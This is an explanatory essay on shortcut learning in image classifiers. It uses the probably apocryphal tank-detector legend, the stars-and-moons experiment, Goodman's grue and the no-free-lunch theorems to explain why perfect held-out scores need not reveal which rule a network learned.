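# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and the story of the tank detector that learned brightness

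## What is the tank story, and what is a shortcut?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, for example "tank" or "no tank". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, using examples that people have already sorted. Sometimes the resulting program gives the right answers for a reason its designers never intended. It relies on some feature of the examples, such as the background, that happened to go with the right answer, and it fails on pictures where the feature and the right answer no longer go together. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

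Researchers had studied shortcut learning under other names before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought several lines of this work together. Those names included "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it. The paper also lists "the tank legend".

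According to the legend, an army neural network seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned only to tell dull days from bright ones. Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, looked for years for an original source and concluded that the events probably never happened. Image classifiers do fail in this way, though, and the story is a convenient place to start because it illustrates nearly every basic term of the subject.

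### The story as people usually tell it

The best-known version of the tank story is in *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on whether one could teach an AI human values by example. The story goes roughly as follows.

The US Army wanted to detect camouflaged enemy tanks automatically. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each group until it classified all 100 of those photographs correctly. They then tested it on the other 100, which it had not been trained on, and it classified every one correctly. The researchers gave the network to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather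 instead of tanks.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had come across several versions of the story without finding its source, and he called it a parable "which might or might not be fact". Neil Fraser (1998) had told it ten years earlier with the same 200 photographs.

The researchers in the story used supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The network's settings, called weights, are numbers that start out random. The network computes an answer for a photograph, and a formula called the loss function measures how wrong that answer is compared with the label. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. After many rounds, the weights amount to a decision rule that gives an answer for any possible photograph. Nobody has written this rule down, so the researchers know what it does only on the photographs they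 have tried and have to infer the rest.

The training set is the 100 photographs used to adjust the network's weights. A perfect score on them means little, because a network with enough weights can store the answers. Yudkowsky describes this as learning 100 special cases, and the scientists in Fraser's version worry that the computer had "merely memorized the answers". The researchers used the other 100 photographs, the held-out test, to check for this. A network that had only stored the first 100 answers would do no better than chance on the second 100, and the odds against getting them all right by chance are about $10^{30}$ to one. The researchers therefore had good reason to rule out memorisation.

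They did not have good grounds for their next conclusion. A held-out test supports a forecast about new cases only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution, with the same kinds of scene in the same proportions. Researchers normally arrange this by shuffling their collected data and splitting it at random. The split makes the test set match the training set, but it does not make either set match the real world. Geirhos and colleagues, who repeat another researcher's description of the i.i.d. assumption as "the big lie in machine learning", think it is rarely justified in real-world settings.

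The Pentagon's photographs came from somewhere else, and in them, tanks no longer went with cloudy skies. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the conditions in which people gathered the training data and the conditions of use. It can be hard to notice by eye. Geirhos and colleagues mention one way to look for it, which is to train a second classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier succeeds, the collections differ.

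Yudkowsky's moral is that even the slightest difference in context removes the statistical guarantee that past success will carry over. He is right, but losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make a network fail. A network that had learned to detect tanks would have lost it too and still passed the Pentagon's tests. The network in the story failed because the rule it had learned was already faulty, which the change in context exposed.

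### Four sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass, which gives four sets, each lying inside the one before.

The outermost set includes every possible rule, even useless ones. One example is "answer 'tank' whenever the picture contains trees", which belongs to none of the inner sets. Every photograph in the story contains trees, so this rule always answers "tank" and is right half the time.

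Some rules give the right answer on every training example, including a rule that memorises them all. A rule that does this but fails on held-out examples from the same source is overfitted, because it depends on details peculiar to the training examples.

A smaller set of rules also passes the held-out test. It includes "answer 'tank' whenever the picture is dull," which gets a perfect score.

The intended solution is the rule that uses the feature the designers had in mind, here the presence of a tank. It still works on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on out-of-distribution data.

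Fraser adds that half of the Pentagon's photographs contained tanks. With that detail, the four rules should score like this:

| Decision rule | Training set | Held-out test | Pentagon's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tank" if there are trees | half right | half right | half right |
| Look the photograph up in a memorised list | all right | chance | chance |
| "Tank" if the picture is dull | all right | all right | chance |
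| "Tank" if there is a tank | all right | all right | all right |

Under this scheme, the tank network's brightness rule is a shortcut rather than overfitting, and the difference has practical consequences. A held-out test exposes overfitting, and more examples from the same source usually reduce it, because memorizing 100 answers doesn't help with 10,000 photographs. Neither step would expose or correct the brightness rule, which would fit another 10,000 photographs of tanks under cloud and forest in sunshine as well as it fit the first 200. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that even very large real image collections usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

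The network did generalise its rule, which was to tell dull pictures from bright ones. It applied that rule to 100 unfamiliar photographs without error, and presumably continued to apply it at the Pentagon. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as "a failure to generalize in the intended direction".

### Stars and moons

Nobody can examine the tank network, so an example that anyone can rerun is more useful. Geirhos and colleagues built a very small one and published the code. Each image contains a white star or a white moon, and the network is trained to classify the shape. In the training set, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network has three layers and is fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before.

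The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. The experimenters then tested it on images in which location no longer indicated the class, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. It had learned to classify the shapes by their location rather than their appearance.

A network of this type can classify by location because its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. If the pixels in the top right and bottom left corners have positive weights and those in the other two corners have negative weights, a single weighted sum is enough to classify the image, with a positive total meaning "star". A rule based on shape has to relate pixels to one another, wherever in the image the shape lies.

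It also makes sense that accuracy fell to chance and no lower, since a network that relies only on one cue should score at chance when that cue has no connection with the class. If the experimenters had swapped the positions of all the stars and moons, a network that used only location would have got every answer wrong. Similarly, a chance score on the Pentagon's photographs fits a collection in which tanks appeared in sunshine about as often as under cloud.

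Location is one of at least three rules that solve the training set. The moons are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also works, as does shape, which a person would normally use. All three rules score alike on held-out images from the same source, so testing on such images can't show which rule a network learned. Moving the shapes makes the location rule fail, but a network that counts pixels would still pass that test. Randomly varying the size of the shapes makes pixel counting fail. Passing one out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only one shortcut, so Geirhos and colleagues expect the intended solution to do well on all the relevant ones.

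In *Shortcuts* (2020), a general-audience article in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis say there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either shape or location, since both are valid solutions under the constraints of the training set-up. That is right as far as the pictures are concerned, but the structure of the network also matters, because a fully connected network can very easily learn the weighted sum described above. A footnote in the 2020 paper's preprint says that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, would by design not take this shortcut. Elsewhere, the preprint says more cautiously that convolutions make location harder to use.

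Animals can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared, just as the network's did when the shapes moved. The story is a useful illustration, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a private communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019.

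### What counts as a shortcut

This scheme depends on which solution is intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this choice is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. If the Army had asked for a program to sort photographs by weather, the same trained network would have been a success. For complex problems, designers mostly cannot write down the intended solution, which is why they use machine learning. They have to convey the solution through their choice of examples.

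According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified, formal definition of a shortcut. Part of the difficulty is that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature. Core and noise features can each be defined on their own: a core feature solves the task if fully learned, and a noise feature has random values. The paper uses Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, in which either the colour or the digit can be used to sort the images into two classes. Calling colour a shortcut here requires comparing it with the digit.

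A definition in terms of probability appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). It splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, with $y$ as the quantity to predict, and requires

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means independence. In training, the spurious part adds information about $y$ beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning then means the predictor relies on the spurious part.

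This formula captures the change between training and use, but read strictly it excludes the clearest example. In the stars-and-moons images, shape completely determines the class, so once the shape is known, location adds no information, in training or afterwards. Location is therefore not a spurious feature under the formula, even though the network plainly relied on it. The formula fits better where the core part leaves some doubt about the class. If a tank is well camouflaged and its visible traces are faint, the weather does add information during training, and a rule that uses it will score better than one that does not.

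A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the collected data but not where the classifier will be used. A shortcut is a decision rule that depends on such a link, whether or not the intended feature would have been enough by itself.

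## Did the tank detector ever exist?

In the early 1960s, engineers at an American electronics company designed a program to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and one of them later remembered it as a success. Nobody has found a document that records a tank detector failing because of the weather. The evidence consists of a conference paper, an earlier report from the same project, a few people's recollections and about two dozen retellings. Most of it is in Branwen's collection, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

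### The Philco project

*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level procedure, developed at Philco in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, for detecting "complex targets" in aerial photographs. At the first level, a set of functions made small decisions about local areas of the photograph. The designers derived these functions from sample images of targets and other things.

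Laveen Kanal recalled the work in a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes. In 1962 and 1963 the team built its classifier from threshold logic units, which add up weighted inputs and output "yes" if the total is high enough. Each unit in the first layer took its input from one of several overlapping patches of the image, and two further levels combined the outputs. The design resembled the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, but the team estimated the weights statistically from the samples instead of correcting them step by step. The Philco classifier therefore doesn't match the many retellings in which the network starts by guessing and improves with each photograph.

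According to Kanal, the method "worked well enough in practice" that the US Army agency paying for the project decided to classify the final reports. Until then the project had been unclassified. The team could not publish its results, and the funding it had expected went to a group working on optical filtering, a rival way of recognising targets.

Kanal's foreword is a participant's recollection of his own project, written nearly thirty years later, and it gives no scores. Neither the foreword nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure, but neither mentions a field trial or a second set of photographs, which would have revealed one. Together they are evidence against an embarrassing failure at Philco, but much weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the tanks themselves rather than something else in the photographs.

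### Fredkin's remark

Edward Fredkin was a computer scientist who founded Information International, a Los Angeles company that worked on digitising images and machine reading of text. In February 2013 he emailed Yudkowsky to say that the tank story "comes from me".

Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a paper on training "a random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

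Fredkin did not claim that anyone had checked. Branwen infers that nobody ever confirmed the suggestion, because the field was small and Fredkin knew many people in it, so he would probably have heard of a confirmation and mentioned it. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from silence. Fredkin's email also dates from 2013, when the story had been in print for two decades, so later versions may have influenced his memory of what he said about the weather. Even so, his is the only firsthand account by a named person of how brightness entered the story.

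### Could the Philco classifier have relied on brightness?

In a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, the Philco engineers discussed correcting photographs for altitude and brightness before classifying them, and wrote that "the Laplacian operation eliminates absolute brightness scale". The 1964 paper also uses a Laplacian in the step that reduces each photograph to black and white.

A Laplacian replaces each pixel's value with a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. In the common form that *Image Sharpening*, a set of laboratory notes, uses as an example, the program multiplies the pixel $p$ by 4 and subtracts the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it:

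$$L = 4p - (a + b + c + d).$$

If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount $k$, then $4p$ and the sum in brackets both grow by $4k$, so $L$ stays the same.

Suppose that a tiny photograph from a dull day has a background value of 40 and contains a tank two pixels long with a value of 60. A second photograph shows the same scene with 100 added to every pixel:

$$
\text{dull}\;\begin{bmatrix}40&40&40&40&40\\40&40&40&40&40\\40&40&60&60&40\\40&40&40&40&40\\40&40&40&40&40\end{bmatrix}
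\qquad
\text{bright}\;\begin{bmatrix}140&140&140&140&140\\140&140&140&140&140\\140&140&160&160&140\\140&140&140&140&140\\140&140&140&140&140\end{bmatrix}
$$

The nine inner pixels have neighbours on all four sides. For those nine, both photographs give the same result:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&-20&-20\\-20&60&60\\0&-20&-20\end{bmatrix}$$

For the left-hand tank pixel, the dull photograph gives $4 \times 60 - (40+40+40+60) = 60$ and the bright one gives $4 \times 160 - (140+140+140+160) = 60$. Without a tank, both photographs would give nine zeros. A classifier that receives only these numbers can detect the tank's outline but not which day was brighter, so it can't use the rule Fredkin suspected.

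The example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because stronger sunlight tends to multiply pixel values rather than add to them. If the second photograph were twice as bright as the first, its tank pixels would come out at 120 instead of 60. A program that turned every positive value white would still produce identical black-and-white pictures, but one that turned only values above 100 white would produce two white pixels for the bright photograph and none for the dull one, so some information about brightness would remain. How much remains therefore depends on the details of the black-and-white step, and Branwen found the paper's description of that step "somewhat opaque". A Laplacian also doesn't remove shadows, because shadows have edges.

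Branwen has a second reason for doubt, which also applies to shadows. The photographs seem to have been taken from an altitude too low for clouds to appear in them, and under similar and possibly controlled lighting. When discussing the paper, Branwen only doubts that the classifier could have relied on overall brightness. The essay's introduction goes further and states that the project could not have run into the problem at all, but the evidence supports only the milder claim.

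### How the story reached print

There is little evidence of the story between the early 1960s and 1991. One person told Branwen they heard it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network, and another remembered a lecturer telling it on a master's course in 1990. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, left it out of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. A version close to Dreyfus's later ones appears in *The Machine That Changed the World*, a documentary series the BBC broadcast in November 1991.

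The story was in print by 1992, when Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, called it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Connectionism is the study of neural networks as models of the mind. They set the story in the early days of the perceptron and gave no source for it. In their version, the army photographed some woods without tanks on a cloudy day and the same woods with tanks on a sunny day, and the network learned to detect shadows. They used it to argue that a network must resemble a human brain to generalise as people do.

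Hubert Dreyfus told the story again the same year in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the revised edition of his earlier book. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who looked for the story's origin, noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the wording is almost the same but omits "the legend of". Without those words, a reader of the book would have taken the events for fact.

Other writers kept the doubt when they retold the story. In September 1994 Fernando Pereira told a "possibly apocryphal" version in RISKS, an online digest about the dangers of computer systems, and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. In his telling, a defence contractor's network had learned to separate two levels of average image intensity. Four years later, Fraser set the story in the 1980s and wrote that the project aimed to fit every tank with a camera and a computer that would warn the crew of enemies hiding behind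 trees.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories in a 2011 video. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that a bottom corner of the page was enough to separate them, because one set had single whole notes there and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and confirmed this. In the second story, a perceptron at an American research institution perfectly separated forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. The researchers discovered "a few hours later" that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light.

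Minsky is the most authoritative person to have told the tank story as fact, and his explanation is technically the neatest, since a difference in developing could affect a whole roll of film. He took part in the events of his first story, but he did not claim to have been present for those of the tank story, and he named no institution, researcher or year. Branwen points out that this makes his account as vague as everyone else's.

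### Versions that cannot all be true

Some later versions differ much more from Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account. In a 2002 lecture for a computer science course at Rice University, the network was inside unmanned tanks in Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. Blay Whitby called the story "a famous AI urban myth" in his 2012 beginner's guide to AI. In his version, a photographer took pictures of tanks on a range in the morning and of the empty range after lunch.

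| Version | When it happened | Difference between the photographs | What the network used | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | Tanks in sunshine, empty woods under cloud | Shadows | It failed on new pictures of the same woods |
| Pereira, 1994 | No date | Different average intensity | Average intensity | It failed on the client's new images |
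| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Tanks under cloud, empty woods in sunshine | Colour of the sky | It failed on the Pentagon's new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Desert Storm | Sharp photographs of friendly tanks under blue sky, poor spy photographs of enemy tanks | Weather and picture quality | Unmanned tanks in a trial shot at everything or nothing |
| Minsky, 2011 | No date | One roll of film darker than the other | Total light | The researchers noticed within hours |
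| Whitby, 2012 | No date | Tanks in the morning, empty range in the afternoon | Angle of the shadows | It answered "tank" when a sand dune hid the tank completely |

Branwen's collection also includes versions in which the network has to tell real tanks from plywood cutouts, or NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks. The versions differ even in how the network fails. In Andrew Ilachinski's 2001 book on cellular automata, it fails as soon as it is given images outside its training set, which sounds like overfitting rather than a shortcut.

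In every version in the collection from before 1998 that mentions the weather, the tanks are in sunshine, as they are in Fredkin's email. Fraser's version is the first to put them under clouds. They are also under clouds in a 2003 textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur, which also mentions 200 photographs, and in Yudkowsky's essay. Most of these writers were probably repeating one another, so the number of versions adds little to the evidence that the events happened.

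Branwen calls the story an urban legend partly because of how it spreads. People hear it in classes and at conferences, attribute it to a respected institution such as the US military, and give exact details that contradict other people's. The story is funny and has a moral, and even writers who believe it is false repeat it. Branwen also argues that when a popular anecdote has a real event behind it, a search usually finds an obscure original that differs from the anecdote but is recognisable. Citations for the tank story stop at Dreyfus, without reaching such an original. By contrast, a popular anecdote about a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, in which the organisers expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision over a summer, can be traced to a 1955 proposal. In it, the organisers asked for ten people for two months and hoped for a "significant advance" on one or more problems.

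Kaufman had reached a similar view in 2015 for his own reasons. He was suspicious because people enjoy the story for making them feel cleverer than the experts, and because nobody from the project had come forward to clarify what had happened. He also argued that the events could have happened only five to ten years before 1992, and that it was odd to call something so recent a legend. He withdrew this argument in 2017, when a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall and he realised how early such work had begun.

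Some unrecorded network may have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. But nobody can name the people, the place or the year, and there is no record of such a failure in the one tank project that produced a paper.

### From a question to a legend

Branwen also proposes that the talk Fredkin heard was Kanal and Randall's, and that the story began there. On this account, neither Fredkin nor the speakers could settle his question on the spot, and people who liked the objection repeated it until the possible flaw was being told as an actual one. The Army had classified the results, so the team published no rebuttal. Later tellers had to invent how the researchers discovered the mistake, which would explain why they disagree about it. Dreyfus then set one version down in print.

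Kanal and Randall did work on recognising tanks, and Fredkin did claim to have raised brightness at a talk about tanks. That the talk was about their work is a guess based on its subject and approximate date, because Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company. Some details don't fit well. He remembered a trained "random net" and pictures of a field with and without tanks, whereas the Philco team calculated its weights statistically and used a collection of aerial photographs. Branwen wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted the team to reduce its images to black and white. If the meeting was in 1963, the question came too late to have given them the idea of removing brightness, which was already in the 1962 report.

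Branwen answers the objection that the talk could have come from another project by arguing that other military programmes would have left reports, some of them since declassified. Some programmes did leave such reports. *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, a partly censored memo that the CIA released in 2005, compares two programmes, one with Air Force support and one about to lose its Navy funding. The same file contains a paper on automatically recognising objects in aerial photographs. Another document from the CIA's files, *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, deals with standardising images before a machine screens them, a step that also interested the Philco team. Philco was one of several groups whose work Fredkin might have heard about.

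It is easier to believe that a question was retold as a fact because a similar change has been documented since. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would spot the fault with the help of LIME, their method for showing which parts of an input a classifier relied on. Branwen found that a year later a blogger was citing it as a network that had gone wrong by accident. The blogger had left out the word "intentionally", much as Dreyfus's second version left out "the legend of".

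### Whether to go on telling it

Fraser admits that his story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because he thinks it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. In a 2003 technical report on pitch detection, David Gerhard also called the story probably apocryphal but the difficulty real. They have a point. A made-up case can be as clear as a real one for teaching why a good test score can mislead, and few real cases are as easy to remember as this story.

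Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. Branwen argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and that listeners can't learn from a myth how often biased data cause trouble or how serious the trouble is. The story doesn't help researchers either, because the developers of a tool such as LIME need real faulty classifiers to test it on. It may also make people complacent by giving the impression that neural networks are toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways, which someone can diagnose by looking at the photographs again. Branwen worries more about systems that pursue the wrong objective competently, a problem that more representative data would not fix.

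The complacency argument is the weakest of these, since Branwen offers no evidence of how listeners react, and many people tell the story to make others more careful. The point about frequency is much stronger. Even in its third edition, Null and Lobur's textbook presents the story as something the US military did, and concludes from it that nobody can understand how a network with more than 10 or 20 neurons reaches its results. Fraser draws a similar lesson and puts the limit at a few dozen. An event that never happened can't support either figure, and nobody can inspect the network to show that the figures are wrong. The story can explain what a shortcut is whether or not it is true, but it should not count as evidence that shortcuts occur.

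There are real examples almost as simple as the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, described one from his own work on recognising insects, in an account that Branwen reproduces. His group had 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol, and the student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich had made what he called "the oldest mistake in the book", although he already knew the tank story. He advised others to randomise the order of the photographs, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

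## Why did a perfect test score prove so little?

In the tank story, the network classified all 100 held-out photographs correctly, so the researchers could be fairly confident that it would make few mistakes on further photographs from the same collection. A classifier that got 3% of such photographs wrong would have less than a 5% chance of achieving that score, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. The researchers' mistake was to take the score as evidence of how the network reached its answers.

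### What 100 correct answers can rule out

Statisticians compare two explanations of a result by asking how probable the result would be under each one. They call these probabilities likelihoods, and their ratio measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over the other.

If the network was guessing, the probability of 100 correct answers is only $2^{-100}$. If it was using the tank rule, the probability is 1, and the same is true of the brightness rule if every photograph with a tank is dull and every other photograph is bright. The perfect score therefore favours the tank rule over guessing by $2^{100}$ to one, but it is no evidence for the tank rule over the brightness rule. Someone who thought beforehand that the tank rule was nine times as likely as the brightness rule should still think so afterwards.

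A few exceptions in the collection would have made a perfect score much stronger evidence for the tank rule. Suppose brightness matches the label in only 95% of the photographs, because a few tanks are in sunshine and a few empty woods are under cloud. The two rules would then disagree on about 5 of the 100 held-out photographs, and the brightness rule would get those wrong. The chance that it would get a perfect score is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so a perfect score would favour the tank rule by about 170 to one. More generally, if brightness matches the label with probability $q$, then $n$ correct answers out of $n$ favour the tank rule by $(1/q)^n$ to one.

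| Photographs in which brightness matches the label | Average score of the brightness rule out of 100 | Chance that it gets all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 50 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |

The last row describes a collection in which brightness is unrelated to tanks and half the photographs contain one. If a fraction $d$ of the photographs are dull, the brightness rule correctly labels $d$ of the tank photographs and $1-d$ of the empty woods, so its overall accuracy is one half for any value of $d$.

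These figures assume that the tank rule never makes a mistake, but a real one would miss some well-hidden tanks. If it got 5% of the photographs wrong, it would also score about 95, and the total would no longer distinguish the two rules. The researchers would have to check the 5 exceptions separately, because the brightness rule would get all of them wrong and the tank rule would probably get most of them right.

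If any of the 100 training photographs had been exceptions to the brightness pattern, a network that used only brightness could not have classified them all correctly. A network could still have done so by using brightness and memorising the exceptions.

### How many rules fit the examples

Brightness is only the cue that someone in the story happened to notice. Many other rules fit the same photographs, and a small example shows how quickly the number of possible rules grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine using the temperature, colour and smell of a bowl of oatmeal to predict whether it will be tasty. If each feature has two possible values, there are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

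Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds. Each tasting halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves four. Those four cover every possibility for the two remaining kinds: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. For each untasted kind, two of the rules predict that it is tasty and two that it isn't, so counting the rules that fit doesn't help predict whether the next one is tasty.

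Yudkowsky makes the same kind of count for black-and-white images 256 pixels square. Such an image has 65,536 pixels, each of them black or white, so there are $2^{65,536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of ways to divide those images into two classes is

$$2^{2^{65,536}}.$$

Each labelled image halves this number, so 100 labels leave $2^{2^{65,536}-100}$ rules that fit. As with the oatmeal, exactly half of them put any given unlabelled image in the "tank" class. A learner that treated all these rules alike would need a label for every possible image, leaving it nothing to predict. It couldn't read the label from the image either, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a picture of a tank has no 65,537th bit marking it as a positive example. The picture is positive only in relation to a particular concept.

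A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Every real network has one. For instance, a network with a million 32-bit weights has at most $2^{32,000,000}$ possible settings and can't carry out more rules than that. This is a tiny fraction of all possible rules, so the network's design excludes nearly all of them before training begins. Training must still select from the rest, and 100 yes-or-no labels can divide them into at most $2^{100}$ groups. Geirhos and colleagues list four things that shape this selection: the network's architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights.

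Most of the $2^{2^{65,536}}$ rules divide the images in ways nobody could describe, and no practical network will learn them, so the count is less alarming than it looks. The tank story needs only two rules. The count proves that a learner must have some bias, which matters for Yudkowsky's argument about human values, but it doesn't measure how often the biases of real networks lead to the wrong rule.

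### Green and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain time $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Before $t$, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The same observations therefore also fit the rule that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that emeralds first examined after $t$ will be blue.

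The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the lesson as the need to distinguish "projectible" predicates from others. People can reasonably extend a projectible predicate, such as "green", from cases they have seen to cases they haven't.

The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but whether that makes the word artificial depends on the language one starts from. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), a set of lecture notes, lists the mention of a time among the usual grounds for excluding "grue", together with restrictions on definitions and appeals to natural properties. Suppose that "bleen" means blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before $t$ and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" was the artificial word.

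Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions, right or wrong. Other philosophers dispute whether this is enough. Even if it describes human practice well, it can't help an untrained network, which has no history of using the word "tank".

The brightness rule is an easier problem than grue, because a photograph of a tank on a sunny afternoon would have distinguished it from a rule that detects tanks. No observation before $t$ could distinguish green emeralds from grue ones. A closer parallel to grue would be a rule that detects tanks correctly until the Pentagon takes delivery and then gives the opposite answers, since it would pass every test the researchers could run beforehand. They could still dismiss it because the network receives only pixels, with no date, but they would know this from the network's design, not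 its score.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of the point about bias. Wolpert first published them in the 1990s and explains them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

In the oatmeal example, six tastings leave four possibilities for the other two kinds of bowl. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, both predictions are right in one of the possibilities, one prediction is right in two of them, and both are wrong in the last. If the four possibilities are equally probable, any learner will be wrong half the time on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what experience suggests.

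The general theorem states that all learning algorithms have the same expected error if two conditions hold. All possible problems must be equally probable, and the error must include only cases outside the training set. (The measure of error also has to be symmetric, as it is when every mistake counts the same.)

In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly holds back part of the data, tests several algorithms on it and chooses the one that does best. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who chooses the one that does worst. Over all possible problems, the two researchers do equally well on average. Preferring the algorithm with the better test score therefore depends on an assumption about the world. Wolpert remarks that this assumption is very hard to write down mathematically, yet nobody disputes it.

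This would make learning hopeless only if all possible problems were equally probable. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that in such a world the labels on the training examples would be completely independent of all other labels. However many tanks a network had seen, the next one would be as likely to be labeled "no tank" as "tank". Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is not very significant that all algorithms are equal there, since none of them can learn.

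Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about the real world. He insists that it isn't enough to reply that real problems are unequally probable, because their probabilities might favour a different algorithm. An algorithm does well when its bias matches the problems people actually give it.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says we can prove that induction works if we assume the world is structured and choose the simplest theory that fits. Wolpert objects to arguments that use simplicity to refute his no free lunch theorems, because they assume a particular distribution of problems. His logic is right, but the assumption is modest,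 and scientists already rely on something like it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that doesn't need the equal weighting. Any procedure that goes directly from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. They add that many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, such as a set of candidate rules. Learning theory can then guarantee that the method will do about as well as that model allows.

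A guarantee of this kind would not have prevented the failure in the tank story, because a method could have satisfied it by choosing either the tank rule or the brightness rule. The no-free-lunch theorem does not explain the failure either. Photographs of woods are full of regularities, and the network found one. A bias towards simple rules is very useful in general, but here it might even have favoured brightness.

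### Did the network fail to generalise?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the failure differently. A network generalises if it gives the same answer to further inputs of the same type, but someone has to decide what counts as the same type. They compared this to intelligence test questions that ask people to continue a sequence. Several answers are possible, but most people agree on which is simple and reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say that it failed to generalise or, equally, that it was using a different definition of the type from the start.

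The second description fits the tank network better, because its rule did carry over to new photographs. That rule in effect defined the class as "taken on a day with this kind of light".

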